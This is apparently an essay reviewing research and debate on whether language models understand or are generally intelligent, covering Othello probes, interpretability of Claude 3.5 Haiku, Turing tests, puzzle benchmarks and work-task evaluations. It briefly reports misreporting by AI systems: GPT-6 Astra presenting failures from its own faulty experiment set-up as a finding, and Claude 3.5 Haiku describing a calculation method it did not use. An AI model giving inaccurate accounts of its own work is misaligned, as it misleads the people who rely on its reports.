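Bender (2024) said in a lecture, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, that a large language model "learns" only which letters and punctuation are likely to come next. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argued that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech and recommend products. In her view, grouping these programs under one name helps to sell them, because a single thing that did all of this would seem able to learn as flexibly as a person.

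Bender is right that a chess program's success is no evidence about a chatbot. But she also wrote that the systems called "AI" are all separate and built for particular purposes, which is a poor description of language models. One model can translate, write code and learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Her objection to the name "AI" therefore does not settle how general any one model is. She never accepted high scores on language tests as proof of understanding, so she has not changed her standard.

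### The training objective and what a model learns

A model's training objective is the quantity that training improves, which in the first stage is how accurately the model predicts the next token. The model learns whatever parameter values improve that accuracy, and the objective does not specify those values.

The fact that a model was trained to predict words doesn't establish what it can do or how it does it. Suppose the training text contains many correct sums. A model could memorise the answers for all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any collection of text contains. A model that reliably predicts the answers to ten-digit sums must have some general method of adding, although its objective is still to predict the next token. But a model can also make good predictions by exploiting shallow clues, as BERT did.

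Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, expressed the sceptical inference mathematically. They described how a language model writes as a random walk, in which each step leads to another token with a probability that depends on the text so far. Nothing in the walk distinguishes true continuations from false ones. A true statement appears only when the likely wording happens to match the facts, or when something outside the model constrains the output. They concluded that making a model bigger improves its probabilities without changing the kind of process it is.

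The description of language models as word predictors is accurate, but it fits anything that produces text one token at a time. One could assign probabilities to the next word a mathematician types, whatever the mathematician was thinking. The description also doesn't explain how a model gets its probabilities. A network cannot store a separate list of them for every possible text, just as no machine could store Block's conversation table. It has to compute them, and researchers can study the computation.

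### The Othello experiments

The board game Othello provided a small world in which to do this. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing them on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they flip the trapped discs to their own colour. One move can therefore flip many discs, and the legal moves depend on all the discs on the board.

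For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and his co-authors trained a network only on lists of Othello moves, such as "E3, D3, C4". They didn't tell it the rules or that there was a board. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. In the main version, the training games consisted of random legal moves, so the network could learn which moves were allowed but had no strategy to imitate. After training on 20 million games, only about 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal. To check for memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, trained another network without any games that began with it, and tested the network on games that did. Its error rate was about 0.02%.

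They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the state of each square from the numbers inside the main network. The probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% when the main network had random parameters, so most of this information came from training.

The network used its record of the board to choose moves. The researchers tested this by changing its internal numbers in the middle of a game until the probe reported that a disc had changed colour, then comparing the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared in the network's training data.

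One worry was that the probe had worked out part of the board state itself, rather than reading it from the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) addressed this with a much simpler probe, which only adds up weighted numbers. It worked once the researchers had it classify discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, rather than by colour. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the test with seven language models and matched the models' internal representations to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples.

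These results refute the claim that a system trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can learn only which items follow which. They do not show that a model trained on ordinary text represents kitchens or marriages equally well, because Othello has a few exact rules and the network saw millions of games in which every move obeyed them.

### Tracing rhymes and sums inside Claude

In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its full-scale language models. Its researchers built a more readable approximation of the network, made up of "features" that each respond to a recognisable concept, such as rabbits or numbers ending in 6. They traced how these features influenced one another, then checked the result by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model and observing how its output changed.

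In one experiment, researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. It produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" had become active before it produced the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that did not rhyme. The model produces one token at a time, but here it had selected the last word before starting the line and wrote the earlier words to fit.

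Another experiment traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the answer as near 92. A second path computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and together the two paths gave 95. The second path resembles a small memorised table of digit pairs, but the network can apply it to numbers of any size. The same features also became active in text without a plus sign, for example when the model was predicting a year in a journal citation.

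When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, in which one carries the 1. It had learned a different method for the calculation itself. It presumably learned the explanation from the many human explanations in its training text, so "parrot" is a fair description of how it explained the sum but not of how it calculated it.

A third experiment bears on Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that nothing inside a model separates true continuations from false ones. The researchers found features that made the model decline to answer, and other features that switched these off when a name was familiar. When asked which sport an invented person played, the model replied that it didn't know. When the researchers strengthened the features for familiar names, it answered that he played chess. This mechanism detects whether a name is familiar, not whether an answer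 is true, and it sometimes fails, but it does more than continue the text with plausible words.

Anthropic's researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. Their examples show that such mechanisms exist in one model, but not how much of its behaviour depends on them.

### Grounding and patchy world models

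Sceptics have two good replies to this evidence, one of which concerns grounding, the connection between symbols and the things they stand for. The Othello researchers knew what a board was and supplied the connection between the network's numbers and the squares. The network had learned a structure that matches a board, but it could not have identified an actual board. Quattrociocchi and colleagues extend this objection to models that accept images, arguing that these models receive processed data and do not explore anything with a body.

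This supports Bender and Koller's claim that such a network lacks meaning in their sense, but not the further claim that it has no model of the world. A structure in the network can track a board even if the network has never been shown a real one. Bender and Koller acknowledged that people also communicate about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and computer file systems. A model that reads and changes files is connected to a file system in much the same way as a person at a keyboard.

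The other reply is that good predictions can come from a bad model of the world. In 2024 Keyon Vafa of Harvard and his colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always proposed a legal turn, but the street map implied by their predictions contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Networks trained on random routes formed more accurate maps, probably because they had seen a wider variety of turns.

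Training to predict can therefore produce an accurate model of a small world, a distorted model of a larger one, or a set of shortcuts. Researchers have to find out which by changing something the network could not have memorised, such as a disc or a street. Harding and Sharadin proposed the same kind of check for capabilities.

### The 2025 Turing test

Bender and Koller predicted that, whether or not passing the Turing test shows intelligence, a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran a test close to the one Turing had described.

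Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to decide which was the person. Nearly 500 people took part, some undergraduates and others recruited online, according to UC San Diego's report *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The researchers told the two newest models to adopt the persona of a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang.

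| System | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

With its persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human significantly more often than the actual people, whom interrogators chose in only 27% of its games. Guessing would give 50%. Llama, a model made by Meta, scored too close to 50% to distinguish from chance.

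*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) had criticised an earlier study by Jones and Bergen for using a very simple version of the test, in which people do badly. The newer study partly addressed this criticism by using Turing's three-party format, and the researchers repeated it with 15-minute conversations. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that GPT-5 passed too.

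The result changed few minds, and the table shows one good reason. ELIZA, which finds keywords and fills in templates, scored about the same as GPT-4o, which can write working software, so the test is a poor measure of ability. GPT-4o failed because it sounded like a polished assistant, and GPT-4.5 won largely by seeming fallible and informal. Bergen concluded that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Searle and Block had decided decades earlier that no conversation could settle the matter, so the result gave them no reason to change their views. The result doesn't refute Bender and Koller either. They could reply that 15 minutes of chat is not a sensitive enough test, and GPT-4.5 had learned from human ratings as well as from text.

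Bergen also suggested that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so, since people had written the personas. A Finnish experiment in May 2026 casts doubt on this. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions for imitating a person. They expected it to fail, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday speech differs a lot from the written language. In 36 games, the judges' final choices were correct in 17 and wrong in 16, and the judges were undecided in 3.

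The model passed by Segersven and Henttonen's criterion, because the judges did not do significantly better than chance. But there were only 36 games, so judges who were moderately better than chance could have produced the same result. The software also told the model how long the human's answer was. The judges' reasons are more revealing than the score, because they show an outdated idea of what a model could write. In 23 rounds the judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human, and they were right in only 2.

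Segersven and Henttonen treat the test as a measure of whether a system can pass as a member of a particular community. In their view, people who dismiss passing as mimicry underestimate how much competence it takes. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a language model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear.

### From "Sparks" to the 2026 Nature comment

Other researchers looked at the breadth of models' abilities instead of imitation. In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", about an early version of GPT-4. They gave it unfamiliar tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and others such as drawing a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete version of AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*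 (2026) credits them with making explicit the claim that language models have a form of general intelligence.

Outsiders could not repeat the experiments on that version of the model, and nobody outside OpenAI could check its training data for similar tasks. The Microsoft team also reported that GPT-4 was weak at planning. It could not write a sensible poem whose last line reversed the words of its first, and the team suspected that this was because it produced one word at a time. Anthropic's rhyming experiment shows that a model that writes this way can still do some planning, though choosing one rhyme in advance is much easier than planning a reversed line.

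In February 2026, UCSD academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in Nature that language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, they described three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation and literacy; expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They judged that models had reached the first two levels, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much less evidence.

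They answered the standard objections by asking whether a person would fail the same requirement. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy website Daily Nous, quotes several of these answers and the replies to them.

- Models invent facts, but people have false memories and assert them confidently. A commenter replied that a human expert can usually say where their knowledge runs out.
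- Models lack a world model, but this requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By this definition, Vafa's taxi networks had at best a poor one, so each model needs testing.
- Models need far more examples than a child, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. That is right about skill, but it assumes that Chollet is wrong to define intelligence as efficient learning.
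- Models have no body, but Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. The philosopher Will Conner replied that Hawking did have a body, and that the serious objection is about learning from an environment's feedback.
- Models don't set their own goals, but an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. Conner found this too quick, since forming new goals in new situations may be part of general intelligence.

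Another philosopher, Daniel Story, noticed that the comment's definition of general intelligence shifted. It was first the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but the comment later dismissed tasks involving movement as an "anthropocentric" requirement.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to relying on behaviour at all. He argued that people infer intelligence in others partly because they know that other people have similar brains, and that it is reasonable to use that knowledge. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that somebody has been making convincing imitations. Maudlin is right that how a system produces an answer matters. But his example of an unintelligent system that gives good answers is a lookup table like Block's, and the Othello and Anthropic experiments found that the networks tested compute many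 of their answers in other ways.

Vannacci (2026) argued in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, that the known mechanism of a language model, the statistical optimisation of token prediction, is enough to explain it without mentioning understanding. But that describes how developers train a model, and nobody could have learned from it that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two paths. A complete account of the neurons in a person's brain might not mention understanding either, but few people would conclude that the person understood nothing.

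In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) object to comparing AI with individual people, because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. Their objection is a good reason to doubt that a model that outperforms one scientist could replace a scientific community. It is a weaker reason to deny that the model is intelligent, since one scientist could not replace the community either.

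### Several kinds of understanding

In a 2023 review, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute took a middle position on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language, a question that then divided researchers almost evenly. They wrote that people understand through concepts, which include expectations about causes and other minds and allow people to generalise from a few examples. Language models rely on correlations across more text than anyone could read. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that these may be different kinds of understanding, each suited to different problems. Models would do best where there is a huge amount of recorded knowledge, and people where there is little data but causes matter a great deal. For example, a model might be better at finding a precedent in 100,000 court judgments, and an engineer at working out why a new type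 of machine has failed.

This makes the dispute easier to investigate by replacing a yes-or-no question with predictions about which tasks each will do well. It also explains how the Nature comment can be right about the breadth of models while Vafa is right about the faults in what they learn. But the boundary is less clear than it looked in 2023. The Othello network learned a compact model of a board from sequences of moves alone, and developers now train language models by rewarding correct solutions as well as likely words. Mitchell and Krakauer still hold "intelligence" to their stricter standard of doing "more with less".

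## What simple mistakes show about a capable system, 2023 to 2026

### The letters in "strawberry"

In 2024 many people discovered that leading language models could miscount the r's in "strawberry". When asked how many there were, GPT-4o and other models often said two instead of three. Because anyone who can spell the word can count its letters, people often cited the mistake as evidence that the models were not intelligent at all.

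Part of the difficulty lay in the form in which a model receives text. To build a vocabulary of tokens, software starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample of writing. Common words end up as one token and rarer ones as several. GPT-4's software cuts "strawberry", at the start of a text, into three tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary:

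```
str = 496     aw = 675     berry = 15717
```

The network receives each token only as a number, and nothing about 15717, the number for "berry", shows that the word contains two r's. The model has to learn the spelling of each token indirectly, from texts that spell words out. When it counts letters, it is in much the same position as a person who has heard a word but rarely seen it written.

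A model can avoid this mistake by first writing the word one letter at a time, because each letter then has its own token. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from September 2024 code-named Strawberry, could do this before it answered and usually counted correctly. Models that answered immediately still made the mistake. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, some users found that it counted three b's in "blueberry".

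Tokens don't fully explain why models miscounted letters, because the models were also bad at counting. In December 2024 Tairan Fu and several co-authors tested a range of models on many words. The models could generally recognise which letters a word contained, but they often miscounted letters that occurred more than once.

A mistake can therefore come from a missing ability, from an obstacle to using an ability the system has, or from both. A user can often remove an obstacle by rewording the request or telling the model to work step by step, but rewording can't supply a missing ability.

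### Competence and performance

Linguists have distinguished competence from performance since Noam Chomsky did so in 1965. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar of the language. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a student who cheats performs well without competence, while an anxious student may perform badly despite having it. In their view, researchers who study language models nearly always worry that a model may succeed without competence and forget that a competent model may fail.

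Van Duijn and colleagues describe a case of the second kind. In a false-belief test, a model is given a story in which, for example, somebody moves an object while its owner is away, and has to identify where the owner will look for it. A model that has had only the first stage of training may fail to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the correct ending than to the wrong one, which is evidence that it tracked what the owner knew.

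In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone proposed three rules for comparing people and machines fairly.

- **Limit the machine as people are limited.** Some programs that label images will change their answer after an alteration too faint for a human eye to detect. People pass this test only because they can't see the alteration, so a fairer test would first reduce the image to the detail that an eye can resolve.
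- **Limit people as the machine is limited.** A program with a fixed list of labels has to pick one even for a meaningless pattern, while a person can call it a meaningless pattern. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou made people choose between the program's label and a random one, they picked the program's label much more often than chance.
- **Fit the task to each.** People and machines may need different versions of a task to show the same ability.

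Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind applied the last of these ideas to an experiment on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. Language models had seemed worse than people at handling these sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen added a short prompt with examples, large models outperformed the people. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in vision research. People can recognise an object in a small piece of a photograph, but their recognition drops sharply once the piece gets slightly smaller. Machines had seemed to lack this sharp drop, but earlier researchers had chosen the pieces by testing people. With pieces chosen for the machine, its recognition dropped in much the same way.

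An evaluator who keeps adding hints to make a test fair will eventually do the task for the machine, as partly happened with one ARC-AGI-3 harness. Help is legitimate if it removes an obstacle unrelated to what the test measures, so an evaluator may explain the answer format but not give away part of the solution.

### The idealised human

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has argued that critics often compare machines with an imaginary human who reasons from principles, ignores irrelevant details and never guesses. Buckner calls this mistake "anthropofabulation", which means taking human thought as the standard and exaggerating how good it is. Papert had made the same complaint about Dreyfus's racetrack example.

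A list of a model's mistakes can mislead readers who don't know how people do on the same problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems in abductive reasoning, or finding the best explanation for a set of facts. People averaged 78.8% overall, but only 48.7% on the problems that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong and 84.6% on those that at least three-quarters got right. A critic who published only the models' failures would therefore have been listing problems that people also find hard. The paper takes the shared errors as evidence that the models were reasoning rather than recalling answers, though the models might also have learned some of those errors from human writing.

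Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of human-centred bias. The first is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the competence the test was meant to measure, without looking for obstacles such as an awkward format or too little room to work. An example is concluding from the "strawberry" error that a model cannot spell. The second is to dismiss a success because the model reached it differently from how a human would, as when someone denies that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add, because it uses two parallel paths instead of carrying the 1.

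A defender of AI could misuse the first point by blaming every failure on an obstacle. Researchers can check such a claim by identifying the obstacle, removing it and running the test again. They have done this, at least partly, for three disputed experiments from 2024 and 2025.

### GSM-Symbolic

In October 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and other researchers at Apple published an experiment on GSM8K, a widely used set of arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. They suspected that models did well partly because the models had seen the problems, or close copies, in training. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways to make 50 versions of the test, which they called GSM-Symbolic. Most models scored lower on these versions than on the original problems, by several points for some small models but by less than one point for GPT-4o.

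The researchers also stressed how much scores varied between versions of the test. Gemma 2 9B, a small model, scored over 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors later pointed out that chance alone produces such variation. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4 points. Across 50 such tests, the expected gap between best and worst is about 18 points. The gap would be smaller if some questions were much easier than others, but a 12-point gap does not indicate unusual fragility.

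A second experiment, which added a relevant-sounding detail that didn't change the answer, had a much larger effect. In a problem retold in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding such details lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from about 95% to 63%, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from about 95% to 77%. The weakest model's accuracy fell by 65 percentage points.

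School problems rarely include a number the pupil doesn't need, so a reader might reasonably assume that small kiwis don't count. But the Apple researchers also showed the models eight worked solutions to the same question without the distracting detail, and this barely helped, so the failure was hard to correct, at least in the models of 2024.

The paper concluded that language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate the steps in their training data. That conclusion is out of date, because later models have written new mathematical proofs that a computer program has checked line by line. The narrower finding about distraction has lasted longer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics problems, with and without a red herring. When the models gave no explanations, the red herring reduced their average accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6%. Accuracy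 on the unaltered problems ranged from 27% to 83%, so the average is a poor guide to the best models. Still, anyone who pastes a long email into a chatbot has reason to check whether the answer uses an irrelevant figure.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and other Apple researchers turned to reasoning models in June 2025 with "The Illusion of Thinking", which tested them on puzzles whose difficulty could be increased one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs of different sizes on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

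The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably solved small towers but none with ten discs. Two other findings made the models look worse. As the puzzles became almost too hard for them, reasoning models began to write less reasoning, though they could have written more. And when the researchers gave the models the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, they still failed at about the same number of discs.

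Alex Lawsen replied within days with three objections in "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", which listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as a co-author.

- Models had a limit on how much they could write, and some said that they were cutting the list short to save space. The checking program counted this as a failure to solve the puzzle.
- Some puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, it can't be done, yet the models lost marks for not doing it.
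- When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, the models wrote one.

Lawsen wrote the reply partly as a joke and later admitted that it contained mistakes. The point about unsolvable puzzles is still correct, and it invalidates that part of the Apple result. The point about length holds only for the tallest towers. If each move takes about ten tokens, ten discs need roughly 10,000 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000. The bare list of moves first exceeds the limit at 13 discs, which require 8,191 moves.

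Small errors can explain much of the remaining collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of a perfect list is 0.999 raised to the number of moves, which is 88% for seven discs, 36% for ten and less than 2% for twelve. On a graph, this would look like a sudden loss of ability, although the model would be equally accurate on every move. Most people would probably also make a mistake if they wrote out the 1,023 moves for ten discs by hand.

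In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and several co-authors repeated two of the Apple researchers' experiments. When they used only solvable river crossings, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs, so Lawsen was right about that puzzle. For the Tower of Hanoi, they let the models give a few moves at a time so that length was no longer a problem. The models still had trouble at around eight discs, so the Apple researchers had found a real weakness there.

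In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They told the model the strategy, asked for one move at a time and took repeated votes on each move until one answer was far enough ahead. The model did not have to discover the method or keep track of the whole task, so the result does not prove that it can plan. But it shows that engineers can build a system that completes a very long task even if the model inside it would fail alone.

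The Apple paper still shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure unaided, even when they had the instructions. But the title's suggestion that their thinking was an illusion does not follow, since the same models wrote working programs for the puzzle.

### Potemkin understanding

In June 2025 Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and two co-authors argued that we can't safely assume a language model can apply a concept just because it defines the concept correctly. Teachers normally make that assumption about pupils. The paper called the appearance of understanding without the ability to use it "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of a Russian legend. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

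"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" (2025) reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The average "potemkin rate" on the classification task was 55%. Random guessing between two options would score 100% on this scale, so about 27% of the classifications were wrong. The average rate for producing and editing examples was 40%.

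People also learn definitions that they can't apply. Mancoridis and her co-authors accepted that people misunderstand things, but argued that they do so in familiar ways and that examiners have chosen questions that expose those errors. A model may make mistakes that no person would, so a short examination that works for people can miss them. This is the proxy argument about chess applied to definitions. The figures describe models that are now far out of date, but the advice to test the use of a concept separately from its definition does not depend on them.

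### Humanity's First Exam

The current evidence on simple mistakes comes from a test that Google researchers released on 24 November 2026 (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, *Humanity's First Exam*). The researchers collected widely shared social-media posts about silly errors, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

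The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions in Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam correctly on a single try. When they had to answer correctly on repeated tries and across a family of questions, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Some of this drop is expected even if errors are random, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

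Kelly and colleagues asked whether models fail easy tasks because they lack the ability or because they use it inconsistently. For the top five models, the cause is mostly inconsistency, since they succeeded at least once in every question family. However, the choice of questions makes failures look more common than they are in everyday use. A question was included only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries and if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person.

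Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This suggests that many of these errors begin when the model misreads the picture, which longer thinking cannot fix. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a more serious weakness in July. Its 17 kinds of visual task included counting tangled loops and counting separate regions in an image. Three people averaged 96.1% on 85 questions. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%, with no correct answers on 11 kinds of task, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Repeated failure on one kind of task, at the highest effort setting, is far better evidence of a missing ability than a single miscount. Both models now have successors, so the scores may no longer describe the best systems.

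### Epoch's test on its own work

While easy questions show one side of jagged ability, the research group Epoch AI examined the other side by giving models its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the design of the first round in October. Six models received 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research articles and planning research. Each model worked without human help in its own workspace, with one attempt and roughly the information a new employee would get.

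Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% of the points on Epoch's marking scheme. They stress that this does not mean AI could do 65% of the job, because a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when a competent researcher would have suspected the set-up.

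In November Epoch published results for six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None met the standard for employees, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models often relied on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

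These tasks come from one small organisation with high standards, so the result may not carry over to other offices. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers a wider range of work. Its Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and measures how often human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. Scores have risen quickly, from 2.5% for the best system when the index came out to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which was a better model and also had better supporting software.

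### Mitchell's case for better measurement

Melanie Mitchell argued in The Yale Review in June 2026 that researchers cannot yet say what AI systems can do because the tests are poor. In people, she wrote, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar ones, but AI's abilities are too uneven for this to hold. A model may score well because it saw the questions in training. It may also score well using a bad method. One network classified skin lesions accurately partly by looking for rulers, which doctors had more often placed beside malignant lesions.

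She proposes borrowing testing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, which also cannot explain how they reach an answer. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview in which she sets out principles for such tests and discusses Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, Hans began to fail. He had been watching for tiny movements that the questioners made when he reached the right number.

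Mitchell's proposal is sound, and it should apply to failures as well as successes. Pfungst changed one condition to find out whether a success was real. Researchers can test a failure the same way, for example by spacing out the letters of "strawberry" or removing the unsolvable river crossings.

Her claim that benchmark scores rarely predict what a system can do in the real world goes further than the evidence. The 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores supports her, but newer models have done better on both benchmarks and freelance projects. Her kiwi example comes from an experiment on models from 2024. It illustrates a type of error, but the newer tests are needed to see how often current models make it.

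### Reliability as part of capability

Harding and Sharadin made reliable success part of their definition of capability, but they did not say how often a model must succeed, and no single figure could suit every use. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries may be very useful when a computer can easily check each answer, as with a formal proof. A pharmacy that fills thousands of prescriptions a week without anyone checking the model's answers may need a success rate above 99%.

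The pattern of the errors matters as much as their number. Suppose two models both answer 90% of questions correctly. The first has an independent 10% chance of error on every attempt, so taking the majority of three answers raises its accuracy to 97.2%, and taking the majority of five raises it to 99.1%. Cognizant's voting method worked because a wrong move was rarely the most common answer. The second model always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong, so asking again doesn't help. It may still be safer if those questions are easy to recognise, because the user can send them to a person.

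A useful statement of capability therefore gives the task, the conditions, the success rate and what happens when someone repeats or slightly changes the question. "It can count letters" is too vague to be true or false about the models of 2024. An employer, a critic or a developer could test the more specific claim that a model usually counts letters correctly if it first spells out the word, and often fails if it answers at once.

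## Surveys and experiments on how people judge machine intelligence

What people already believe about machines may affect how they interpret a test result, however carefully the test is worded. Most evidence for the AI effect consists of remarks by individual critics, which can't show how common the tendency is. Psychologists have tested similar tendencies, but not quite the AI effect itself. They have found that news about AI changes which traits people consider essential to being human, and that people often think less of creative work if they believe a machine made it.

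### Santoro and Monin's experiments

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford University became interested in the subject when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. Simmons (2023) reports in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* that people discussing such milestones struck the two researchers as defensive and kept bringing up what AI could not yet do. In 2023 Santoro and Monin published five studies with a total of 5,111 participants.

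The researchers began with a list of 20 human traits. They expected people to see ten of these as shared with AI, including using logic, using language, remembering things and recognising faces. They considered the other ten distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, holding beliefs and feeling love. To check the division, they asked 200 people to rate how capable humans and AI were of each. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared traits and large for the distinctive ones.

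In the main experiment, about 400 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and about 400 others read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential.

The remaining studies tested other explanations, including that people were reacting to any non-human thing described in human terms and that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, the researchers simply told participants that AI was advancing. Monin told Simmons that the distinctive traits gained importance every time.

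Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people who read about AI would see the traits humans share with it as less essential to being human. This prediction was the closest to the AI effect, but it was wrong. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report that these people considered logic and language just as essential as before.

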